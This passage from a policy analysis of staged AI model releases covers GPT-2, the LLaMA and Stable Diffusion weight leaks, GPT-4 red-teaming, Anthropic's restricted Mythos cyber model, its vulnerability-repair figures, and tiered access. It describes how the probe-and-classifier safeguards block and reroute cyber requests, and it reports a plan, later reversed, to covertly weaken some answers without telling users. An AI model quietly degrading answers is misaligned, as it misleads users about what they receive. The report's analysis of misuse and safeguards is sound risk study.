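Critics objected within days. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who work on language reacted mostly negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract press coverage. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, justified the decision to the magazine by saying that AI researchers would one day need precedents for handling dangerous work and that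 somebody had to create them.

The lack of observed misuse does not settle whether GPT-2 was dangerous. OpenAI would have found little misuse if staged release kept a dangerous model from the wrong people, or if the model was never much use to them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of finding no strong evidence of misuse was 90% in the first case and 95% in the second. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then give the second a probability of about 51%. People may also have misused the model where OpenAI could not see them.

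From August 2019, anyone could download the 774-million-parameter model, and readers found its text almost as credible as the full model's. If text of that quality had been enough to cause a wave of fake news, some of it should have appeared that autumn. Its absence is some evidence that the danger was small in 2019, though less than three months passed between the third release and the fourth.

OpenAI last revised *Release Strategies* on 13 November, eight days after it published the full GPT-2 model. Its published monitoring therefore ends too early to show whether misuse rose after the full release, which would have been the best test of staging.

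Clark later concluded that being right about a danger is different from being right about when it will arrive. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his comparison with investors who correctly predict a crash but run out of money before it happens. On this view, OpenAI identified a real risk but used staged release on a model too weak to need it.

### Stable Diffusion and LLaMA leak

In both of these cases the developer limited access at first, and the weights escaped.

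Stability AI's Stable Diffusion turned written descriptions into realistic images. Critics feared above all that people would use it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The company ran a beta test through its hosted service and gave researchers early access to the weights, which leaked after 12 days. The leak only made the weights public sooner, since Stability AI had always planned to publish them and did so in August 2022.

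On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Citing the risk of misuse, it sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, for non-commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a download link for the weights on the message board 4chan, and within days programmers had the smallest model running on ordinary laptops. In July Meta released Llama 2 with open weights and a licence that allowed most commercial use.

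A developer that sends out weights has to trust every recipient. If each recipient independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 10% for 100 recipients, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. OpenAI shared the full GPT-2 with a few partners in 2019, and no leak came to light in the six months before it published the weights. LLaMA went to many more recipients and did leak. This is consistent with the calculation, but demand for LLaMA was also much greater, and two cases are very weak evidence.

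These leaks show that a release stage in which outsiders hold the weights can end within days, whatever the developer intends. They are not evidence against hosted previews. It is unclear how much harm the leaks themselves caused, because nobody tracked misuse of the leaked copies separately. Both companies also went on to publish weights openly, so there is no later period of private access for comparison.

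There is better evidence of how people used Stable Diffusion after its release. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how dedicated communities formed within months to produce non-consensual sexual images. Neither the model's licence nor its removable filter for explicit images stopped them. DreamBooth, a tool released in September 2022, then let people teach the model a particular person's appearance from three to five photographs.

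Kamachee and colleagues contrast this with DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched in April 2022. OpenAI kept it on its own servers, removed explicit images from the training data, screened requests and outputs, and suspended suspicious accounts. The researchers know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale for sexual images of specific people. Because the two models differed in all these ways, comparing them doesn't show the effect of any one difference. The comparison is also weak evidence about staging, because Stable Diffusion had a beta phase too. The problem was that Stability AI reported no attempt to use that phase to find out whether the model could produce this kind of abuse.

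### GPT-4's months of private testing

GPT-4 was much more capable than any language model OpenAI had offered before, and the company worried that it could help people with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, among other things. OpenAI finished initial training in August 2022 and launched the model on 14 March 2023. In the roughly seven months between, more than 50 outside experts in fields including cybersecurity, biological risk and international security tried to make it do harmful things.

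OpenAI changed the model in response. For instance, after testers got advice on making dangerous chemicals, it collected more training examples to teach GPT-4 to refuse such requests. The system card shows answers from an early version and the launch version side by side. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content. That figure compares two different models on the company's own tests, so it does not measure what the seven months achieved. Comparing the early GPT-4 with the launched one would come closer, though it would still measure refusals rather than misuse.

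Some of GPT-4's testing before its official launch took place in public. Microsoft put an early version of the model into its Bing search engine in a limited preview that began on 7 February 2023, five weeks before the launch. Some users got hostile and erratic replies in long conversations, and on 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at five exchanges.

Of the cases here, GPT-4 has the clearest record of a developer finding faults early and acting on them. The Bing preview also revealed within days a problem that months of expert testing had not prevented, which fits the earlier argument that limited early use exposes common faults well. But OpenAI could also have continued safety training after a public launch. The record doesn't show how many harmful answers users would have received during that training, or whether anyone would have acted on them.

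### Video generators and sexual deepfakes

By 2025 people could make convincing sexual videos of real people, sometimes from a single photograph. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse that year, up from 13 in 2024. In a study published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, Kamachee and colleagues examined which models people used to make such videos and what the models' developers had done to prevent this.

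The researchers began with all general-purpose video models on Hugging Face that were from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. These fell into ten families. The researchers then counted search results for each family on six Reddit forums, on Civitai, the main site for sharing models adapted to sexual content, and on an archive of models from Civitai. For each family, they divided its share of the explicit results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means people used or discussed the model disproportionately for explicit content. Alibaba's Wan 2.x, for example, had 40.08% of the results on the explicit Reddit forums and 15.79% on the ordinary ones, a ratio of 2.54.

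| Model family | Reddit results | Adapted models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | No data |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No data |

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the first four families in the table are used disproportionately for explicit content. The evidence is good for Wan 2.x, which exceeds 1 on every measure. The evidence for each of the other three rests on a single measure, and LTX-Video's values range from 0.04 to 2.33 across the measures.

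To link these patterns to developers' choices, the researchers read each family's technical documents for five kinds of precaution: filtering explicit material out of the training data, making the finished model resist misuse, testing it for explicit output, staging its release, and banning non-consensual images in the licence. Most developers reported very little, and none of the ten mentioned a staged release.

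Because of that last result, the study cannot show whether staging works. Finding an effect would require some models with a staged phase and some without, and the sample does not include both. A developer may also have staged a release without reporting it. The researchers wrote to all ten, and only the developers of CogVideoX replied, briefly. The study's recommendation that developers stage open-weight releases rests on the general argument for learning from early use.

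Five of the ten families had licences that mentioned non-consensual images. Stable Video Diffusion's licence prohibited them in two sections, but the model still had a Reddit ratio of 1.90, while Mochi 1 had no such clause and a ratio of 0.05. This comparison shows no sign that a licence clause deters anyone, though ten families are too few for a firm conclusion.

The study's most useful comparison is between the training data of three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained version 1.x on barely filtered web images, removed adult content for 2.x in November 2022, and apparently relaxed the filter for SDXL in July 2023.

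| Version | Adult images filtered from training | Explicit adapted models on Civitai | Explicit models per other model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.x | No | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x | Yes | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Apparently not | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Version 2.x had about 200 times fewer explicit models than 1.x, but much of the drop occurred because hardly anyone adopted 2.x. The ratios imply about 76,000 other adapted models for 1.x and 930 for 2.x. Relative to ordinary use, explicit use fell by a factor of about two and a half. Some users said they had abandoned 2.x because it could not produce explicit images, so the filter probably also caused part of the decline in ordinary use. Those users could return to 1.x, which was still available, and the figures do not show that total abuse fell.

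Other limits affect all the study's comparisons. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers did not search for non-consensual images, so they counted explicit content in general and assumed that abuse follows the same pattern. They could include only sites that display the number of search results, and they looked only at English-language platforms. An observational study also cannot separate the effect of a developer's precautions from other reasons people choose a model, such as its quality.

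Keeping a model hosted does not guarantee against misuse either. The researchers also examined xAI's Grok Imagine, a closed model that deliberately allows explicit videos, and in November 2025 found a ratio of 0.58 on Reddit. Weeks later, users made sexualised images from photographs of real people with Grok's image editor, at a peak of 7,751 in an hour.

### What case records can show

A case record can show that something is possible and how quickly it happened. Two master's students copied a withheld model, and LLaMA's weights leaked within a week. A developer that claims its restricted weights will certainly stay restricted has to explain why its arrangements are better than Meta's. Records can also show whether a developer changed anything because of an early stage, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

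No record shows what would have happened if these models had been released immediately. Comparing confirmed misuse per million sessions before and after each stage opens, with the same monitoring, would provide some evidence. If the rate jumps at general release, the earlier restrictions were probably keeping misusers out. They may still have only postponed the harm, unless defenders used the delay to make later attacks fail.

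A developer could learn more by choosing at random which eligible organisations get access first and comparing their outcomes with those of organisations still waiting. None of the developers described here ran such a trial. It would work for frequent events, such as software flaws repaired or accounts suspended, but not for a rare catastrophe, because either group would have too few cases. It would also miss harm to people outside both groups.

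## Claude Mythos Preview and the attempt to give defenders a head start

OpenAI staged GPT-2's release mainly to learn how people would use the model. Anthropic had a narrower aim when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public on 7 April 2026. It wanted to give defenders the head start described earlier. This is the best-documented attempt yet to do this, because flaws and repairs are easier to count than disinformation.

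### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose skill at writing and reasoning about code also made it very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the restricted release, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

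To use a flaw, an attacker usually needs an exploit, a piece of code that turns the mistake into access or damage. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) cited a test that Anthropic ran on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. Willison also looked up the OpenBSD repair in the public code history and found a correction from March surrounded by code about 27 years old. Willison granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but thought the caution was justified in this case.

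Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and feared that some would release them without adequate safeguards. In *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026), it wrote that no developer, including Anthropic itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. The restricted period therefore gave Anthropic time to build safeguards and gave defenders time to repair software.

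Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview on the day it withheld the model. Almost none of the card's readers could use the model, but Anthropic could still use the card to warn software companies and governments about abilities that other models would soon have. Most readers could not repeat the tests, however, and had to rely on the few outsiders with access. One of them, Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called the promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", a charge that is harder to refute when the model has not been released, even if every number in the card is right.

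### Who got access

Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They could all use it to search for vulnerabilities in their own code and in open-source code, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

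On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more partners from over 15 countries. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. The new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had mostly lacked. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could be catastrophic if successfully attacked, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

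This is a sensible way to use a scarce resource, since one repair at such a supplier protects everyone who depends on it. But it leaves out users such as regional hospitals, which have to install the repair. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the best tools, but Glasswing had only roughly 200 partners in June. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. In October it moved the Glasswing partners into one tier of a larger trusted access programme.

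Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that a handful of outsiders reached the model through a contractor's environment on launch day. They reportedly did not use it for attacks, but they still had access about two weeks later. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that unauthorized access was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use the model. He also inferred, without offering evidence, that China must already have gained access.

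The incident was less damaging than the LLaMA leak because Anthropic still hosted the model and could revoke access, though only access it knew about. Defenders still gain a head start if most attackers lack the model, but after the incident Anthropic could not safely assume that the most capable attackers lacked it. Adding 150 organisations also gave Anthropic more people and contractors to watch.

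### From a suspected flaw to an installed repair

Anthropic gave partners the model and also used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outsiders can follow the scanning work. After a flaw is found, several people have to act on it before anyone is safer.

1. **Finding.** The model reads the code and records a candidate, which may be a real flaw or a mistake.
2. **Checking.** One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, reproduces the problem, rates how serious it is and looks for an existing repair.
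3. **Reporting.** The project's maintainers receive a private report. Some maintainers ask for reports straight away, without the check.
4. **Repair.** The maintainers write, test and release a corrected version, known as a patch. In May, Anthropic put the average for a serious flaw at two weeks.
5. **Installation.** Everyone who runs the software has to update it.

By convention, whoever finds a software flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first. The delay gives users time to update. Anthropic follows this convention, but plans to allow only 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

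Nobody has counted how many devices have received the patches for the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed, and its *Measuring LLMs' Impact on N-day Exploits* (2026) attributes a large share of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it, but the owners of those devices are protected only once their devices run the fixed version.

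### The count from May to November

By 22 May the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious (high or critical severity). Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

If the unchecked candidates resembled the checked ones, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had repaired about 2% of them. Anthropic said so few had been repaired because most of the 90-day periods had barely begun, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

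Later figures help separate these explanations. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) keeps running totals for flaws of every severity. The May column below comes from an earlier version of the dashboard, and the August column comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

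| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 4,576 (91.4%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | – | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | – | 3,635 |
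| Repaired | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The 90-day period explains only part of the delay. Coopersmith (2026) recorded in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, that the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May were spread over 281 projects. By late August, all of these had been reported more than 90 days earlier. Maintainers had repaired 421 flaws in total by then, so even if every repair had gone to this first batch, about three quarters would have remained open. Counting unannounced patches would lower that share somewhat.

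Overload fits the figures better. Maintainers repaired about three flaws a day both from May to August and from August to November, while the number of new candidates rose from about 33 a day in the first period to 174 in the second. The outside firms kept pace over the summer and then fell behind. The number of candidates they had not checked was about 21,100 in May, about the same in August, and 31,600 in November. Some of those had gone to maintainers unchecked.

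From May to November, maintainers fixed roughly 3% or 4% of the outstanding reported flaws each month, less than the 5% assumed in the slow case of the earlier head-start calculation. This estimate is rough because it depends on when each flaw was reported and because the method of counting changed. The May figures covered only Mythos Preview, while the November figures include other Claude models. Anthropic also removed many duplicates in November.

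### Repairs that outsiders cannot see

The partners may have done much better than the open-source maintainers, because a company that finds a flaw in its own product can assign its own staff to fix it. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, but Anthropic did not say how many of these Cloudflare had fixed.

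The largest figure comes from a survey of partners. Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*, reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them serious. Only some partners answered, and fewer than half of those said how many flaws they had patched. Partners with impressive records had more reason to reply than those with many unpatched flaws. The survey's count also can't be added to the dashboard's total, because partners scan open-source code too and the two counts may overlap. The survey is good evidence that partners used the model heavily, but it doesn't show what share of the flaws they fixed.

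Another figure in Anthropic's May update complicates the case for withholding the model. Businesses had used Claude Security, which is based on the publicly available Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By the same date, maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code. The flaws they patched may also have been simpler. Even so, a publicly available model was already helping defenders fix many flaws, so Mythos Preview should be credited only with what such models could not have done.

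### The dispute over the figures

The security writer Schneier (2026) was an early critic. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of them. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it.

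The complaint about repairs has held up reasonably well. The one about secrecy is harder to judge, since publishing the details of an open flaw would help attackers. Anthropic has partly answered it with a public ledger. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description that can't be used to work out the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written this exact description by the time it published the hash. A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw was serious or that no one else had found it. According to November's figures, the ledger held 7,349 entries, about a fifth of all candidates.

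Schneier's short post contains no data on whether Mythos was better than other models. Anthropic's Firefox test compares it only with an earlier Anthropic model, and measures the ability to exploit flaws, not to find them. Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but not the most sophisticated ones.

A sharper dispute followed in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the company's researcher Patrick Garrity, compared 217 repaired flaws with 37,966 findings and called the result "a staggering failure". Anthropic's dashboard for the same date listed 629 repairs.

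Both numbers come from Anthropic. The 629 are reported flaws for which the maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The 217 are the entries that Anthropic has labelled as fixed in its ledger. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) treats the 217 as part of the 629, which leaves 412 flaws with a patch but no such label. Anthropic's glossary does not explain why. Garrity noticed the same mismatch in September, when the figures were 421 and 202, and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly.

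The higher number is the better measure of repairs because it counts released patches, while the lower one counts labels. The choice of measure affects the trend even more. VulnCheck reported only 15 more fixes between September and November, while the dashboard's total rose by 208. The ledger also appears to be incomplete, since by November Garrity had found 442 public records of flaws (CVEs) that credited Anthropic, although a flaw can have a CVE before it has a patch.

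The 629 repairs are 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported and 1.7% of all its candidates. The 12% figure is the fairer measure of maintainers' work, because they cannot repair flaws that nobody has told them about. The 1.7% figure is a better measure of the head start, because an attacker with a similar model could find a flaw whether or not Anthropic had reported it. But it understates the head start, because some candidates are false or trivial.

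VulnCheck also misread the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry is labeled a duplicate when it describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic had already reported many of these duplicates to maintainers, who therefore had to read about the same bug twice. Others did sometimes fix flaws first. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck had earlier described one in OpenSSL that a group called AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

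Garrity's doubts about the 94.2% accuracy rate are better founded. The rate covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms had checked. It also counts flaws as valid even if they had already been reported or the maintainer was unlikely to fix them. The model's severity ratings are even less reliable. Among flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated by September, 91.5% were serious by the model's ratings and 51.3% by the maintainers'.

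Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its post with an advertisement for its products. This is a reason to check its interpretation, though its figures match Anthropic's records. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion and had not answered questions from Infosecurity Magazine when Poireault (2026) published *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

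### What the reports cost maintainers

The curl project shows how such error rates affect the people who read the reports. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In May, he received five findings from Mythos that were labeled as confirmed. Hours of checking showed that three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real flaw of low severity.

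A larger batch arrived in the autumn. Of 34 reports whose results Stenberg had published by November, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, six described minor ones, and nine were awaiting a decision. Stenberg had therefore rejected 76% of the 25 reports he had decided on, compared with the outside firms' rejection rate of about 6%. VulnCheck treats this as evidence against the 94.2% figure. However, it attributes the batch to OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic launched in October to send maintainers reports without human review, while the firms' rate applies to reports that people had checked. Curl is also only one project, and may have fewer serious flaws left to find than most.

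Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner because human review had become the bottleneck. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Projects must ask to join, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for those that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Skipping human review gets reports out faster but leaves the checking to maintainers, who had been overloaded in May.

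Some of the burden comes from outside Glasswing. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, as saying that AI-written reports went from obviously wrong to good and real about a month before the April launch. By then Stenberg was spending hours a day on a flood of reports, many of them very good. In late October curl stopped accepting private reports of minor and medium flaws, and it now asks people to post them publicly.

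More careful checking may produce a higher repair rate. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning service that verifies each finding before reporting it with evidence. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 96 of them, or 80%. Cornelißen stands to benefit from the comparison too, and eight flaws per project are much easier for maintainers to handle than hundreds. Still, Anthropic's far larger effort had led to only about as many repairs by 22 May.

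### Few known attacks

VulnCheck also keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. By November, the list included two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. Garrity concluded that the evidence didn't match the danger these flaws were supposed to pose.

Security specialists interviewed by Todd read the low figure differently. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, said that attackers choose flaws by how easily they can reach them and what they would gain, so a serious flaw can go unused. Ram Varadarajan, head of another firm, took the figure to mean that finding flaws had never been the bottleneck, and that knowing which ones matter is harder. Diana Kelley, a security chief, argued that a flaw can be worth fixing before it is used in an attack, but added that a large number of recorded flaws doesn't prove value either.

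The figure could reflect success as well as hype. A flaw may go unexploited because maintainers fixed it and users installed the patch before attackers learned of it, or because it was never useful to attackers. Two exploited flaws out of 442 are also too few to show that these flaws are unusually safe, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.6%. That range includes the 1.3% that VulnCheck found for AI-discovered flaws in the first half of 2026 (14 of 1,061), which is roughly the rate for flaws in general.

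More importantly, the 442 include only flaws with public records. They leave out the thousands that Anthropic has yet to report or disclose, and users have no defence against those. An attack using one of them might also go unnoticed, or investigators might not connect it with an entry in a private queue.

### Whether defenders gained time

Defenders used the early access to improve their software. Mozilla made 271 repairs and 629 were made in open-source projects, some of them for serious flaws. Glasswing probably brought some repairs forward, and it almost certainly found flaws much faster than people could fix them. For open-source software, more people to check reports and write patches would have helped more than a longer restricted period. Anthropic reached a similar view by June, when it said it would shift its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed.

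How long the lead lasted depends on what counts as an equivalent model. About four months after the launch of Glasswing, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which Axios described as nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. In late August, more than 4,000 flaws that outside firms had confirmed still had no known patch, although some were duplicates or not worth fixing. If GLM-5.3 could find and exploit many of the rest, the lead ended with most of the known patching still to be done, but if it could find only the easier ones, defenders still had time to patch the others.

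Researchers could test this by running the first comparable rival model on the software as it stood on 7 April and seeing which of Anthropic's confirmed flaws it also finds. The share of those flaws that users had already patched when the rival came out would measure how much of the danger the head start had removed. Running an older public model on the same code would show which flaws defenders could have found without Mythos Preview. Anthropic's ledger would help with the dates, but researchers would need to add data on patch installation.

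Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June, eight weeks after the first 50, so one could also compare how many serious flaws each group repaired in April and May. The groups already differed, because the first included some of the world's largest technology companies. A fair comparison would therefore have to account for each organisation's repair rate before April, and both groups would have to disclose their private repairs. Anthropic would also have to name the partners, most of whom it left out of the launch announcement.

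Epoch AI, a research group, tracks serious security flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. It found a spike in disclosures, and considers it almost certain that easier discovery explains part of the rise. Several of the 21 were named as launch partners, but others, including Adobe, Intel and SAP, were not. Comparing the two groups would show whether those with early access disclosed more flaws. Public records alone will not settle whether the head start helped defenders, because they leave out flaws that companies found and kept private, and a rise in disclosures could mean either better defence or more flaws visible to attackers.

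## Tests of tiered access, and reports of misuse after release

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class under two names. Every customer could use Claude Fable 5, but safeguard classifiers kept it from answering many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights with some of those restrictions removed, and at first only Project Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic kept this arrangement when it upgraded Fable and Mythos to version 5.1 on 1 September and to version 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the November release.

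Staging by safeguards lets people who need help with accounting or ordinary programming get the new model at once. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. But protection now depends on software sorting requests correctly, whereas with Mythos Preview it depended mainly on who had an account.

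### What happens to a request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the checks that apply when a user asks for a working exploit for a software flaw. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers version 5.2, describes what the user sees.

1. **Screening.** A probe, which examines the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
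2. **Classification.** A separate language model, trained for this task, examines the conversation. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block the request.
3. **Switch.** If the system blocks the request, Claude's apps run it again on a less capable model. For offensive cybersecurity this is Claude Opus 4.8.
4. **Answer.** The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

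Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too. Biology requests similarly go to the newer Opus 5, but no model answers attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The checks cover files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message, so text the user didn't type can cause a block. Developers who use the API have to set up the switch themselves.

Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's cyber tests, so its results were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable gives attackers no uplift over Opus 4.8. Attackers may still get as much help from Fable as they would from Opus 4.8.

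Fable also redirects a narrow set of requests about building frontier AI models, such as the design of specialised chips. At launch Anthropic planned to handle some of these by altering the request or steering the model without telling the user. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this a serious mistake. After widespread complaints, Anthropic made the redirection visible within 48 hours. Misusers can now see that their request was flagged, but without that notice honest users could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best Fable can do.

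### What Mythos adds

Anthropic's tests suggest that the restricted models differ from public ones mainly in how well they exploit flaws, and much less in how well they find them. The table compares Mythos with Opus 5, a public model. In the open-source test, each model had to find a flaw without hints and then develop an attack. In the Firefox test, each model started from known crashes. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 without safeguards.

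| Result | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found a flaw in open-source software | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Took full control of the open-source program | 4 times | 13 times | 17 times |
| Wrote a working Firefox exploit, out of 250 trials | 131 | 221 | 245 |

These results support a change that Anthropic made in September. Since version 5.1, Fable has been allowed to look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, which defenders usually have. It still blocks requests to search compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers more often have to work from those. It also blocks requests to write exploits. The public can therefore use Fable to find flaws in source code, since Opus 5 already matched Mythos at finding flaws, while exploit writing, at which Opus 5 lagged, is limited to vetted users.

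Public models may not lag behind restricted ones for long. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, another public model, scored 67.6% without safeguards on CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks. That was higher than the 61.7% scored by Mythos 5.1, a restricted model from a few weeks earlier, but lower than the 76.3% scored by Mythos 5.2. Anthropic therefore puts cyber safeguards on its public Opus and Sonnet models as well.

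Since August, Anthropic has also let business customers use Mythos without prompting it directly. They run it inside Claude Security, which scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific result, because they cannot ask the model for an exploit instead. This suits a hospital that wants its software repaired, but it is less useful to a researcher who needs to follow up an unexpected finding.

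### Three tiers for security professionals

Anthropic has run a Cyber Verification Program since April. It originally gave vetted security teams a single level of reduced blocking on Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, the company added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers, as described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the terms.

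| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended users | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Firms and in-house teams that break into systems to test them | Teams authorised to test systems such as power grids and aircraft software |
| Work unblocked | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Tests of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
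| Open to individuals | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its registration details and, for Red Team Access, evidence that it does red-team work. For a testing firm, this can be a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and a redacted report, contract or client reference, among other things. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

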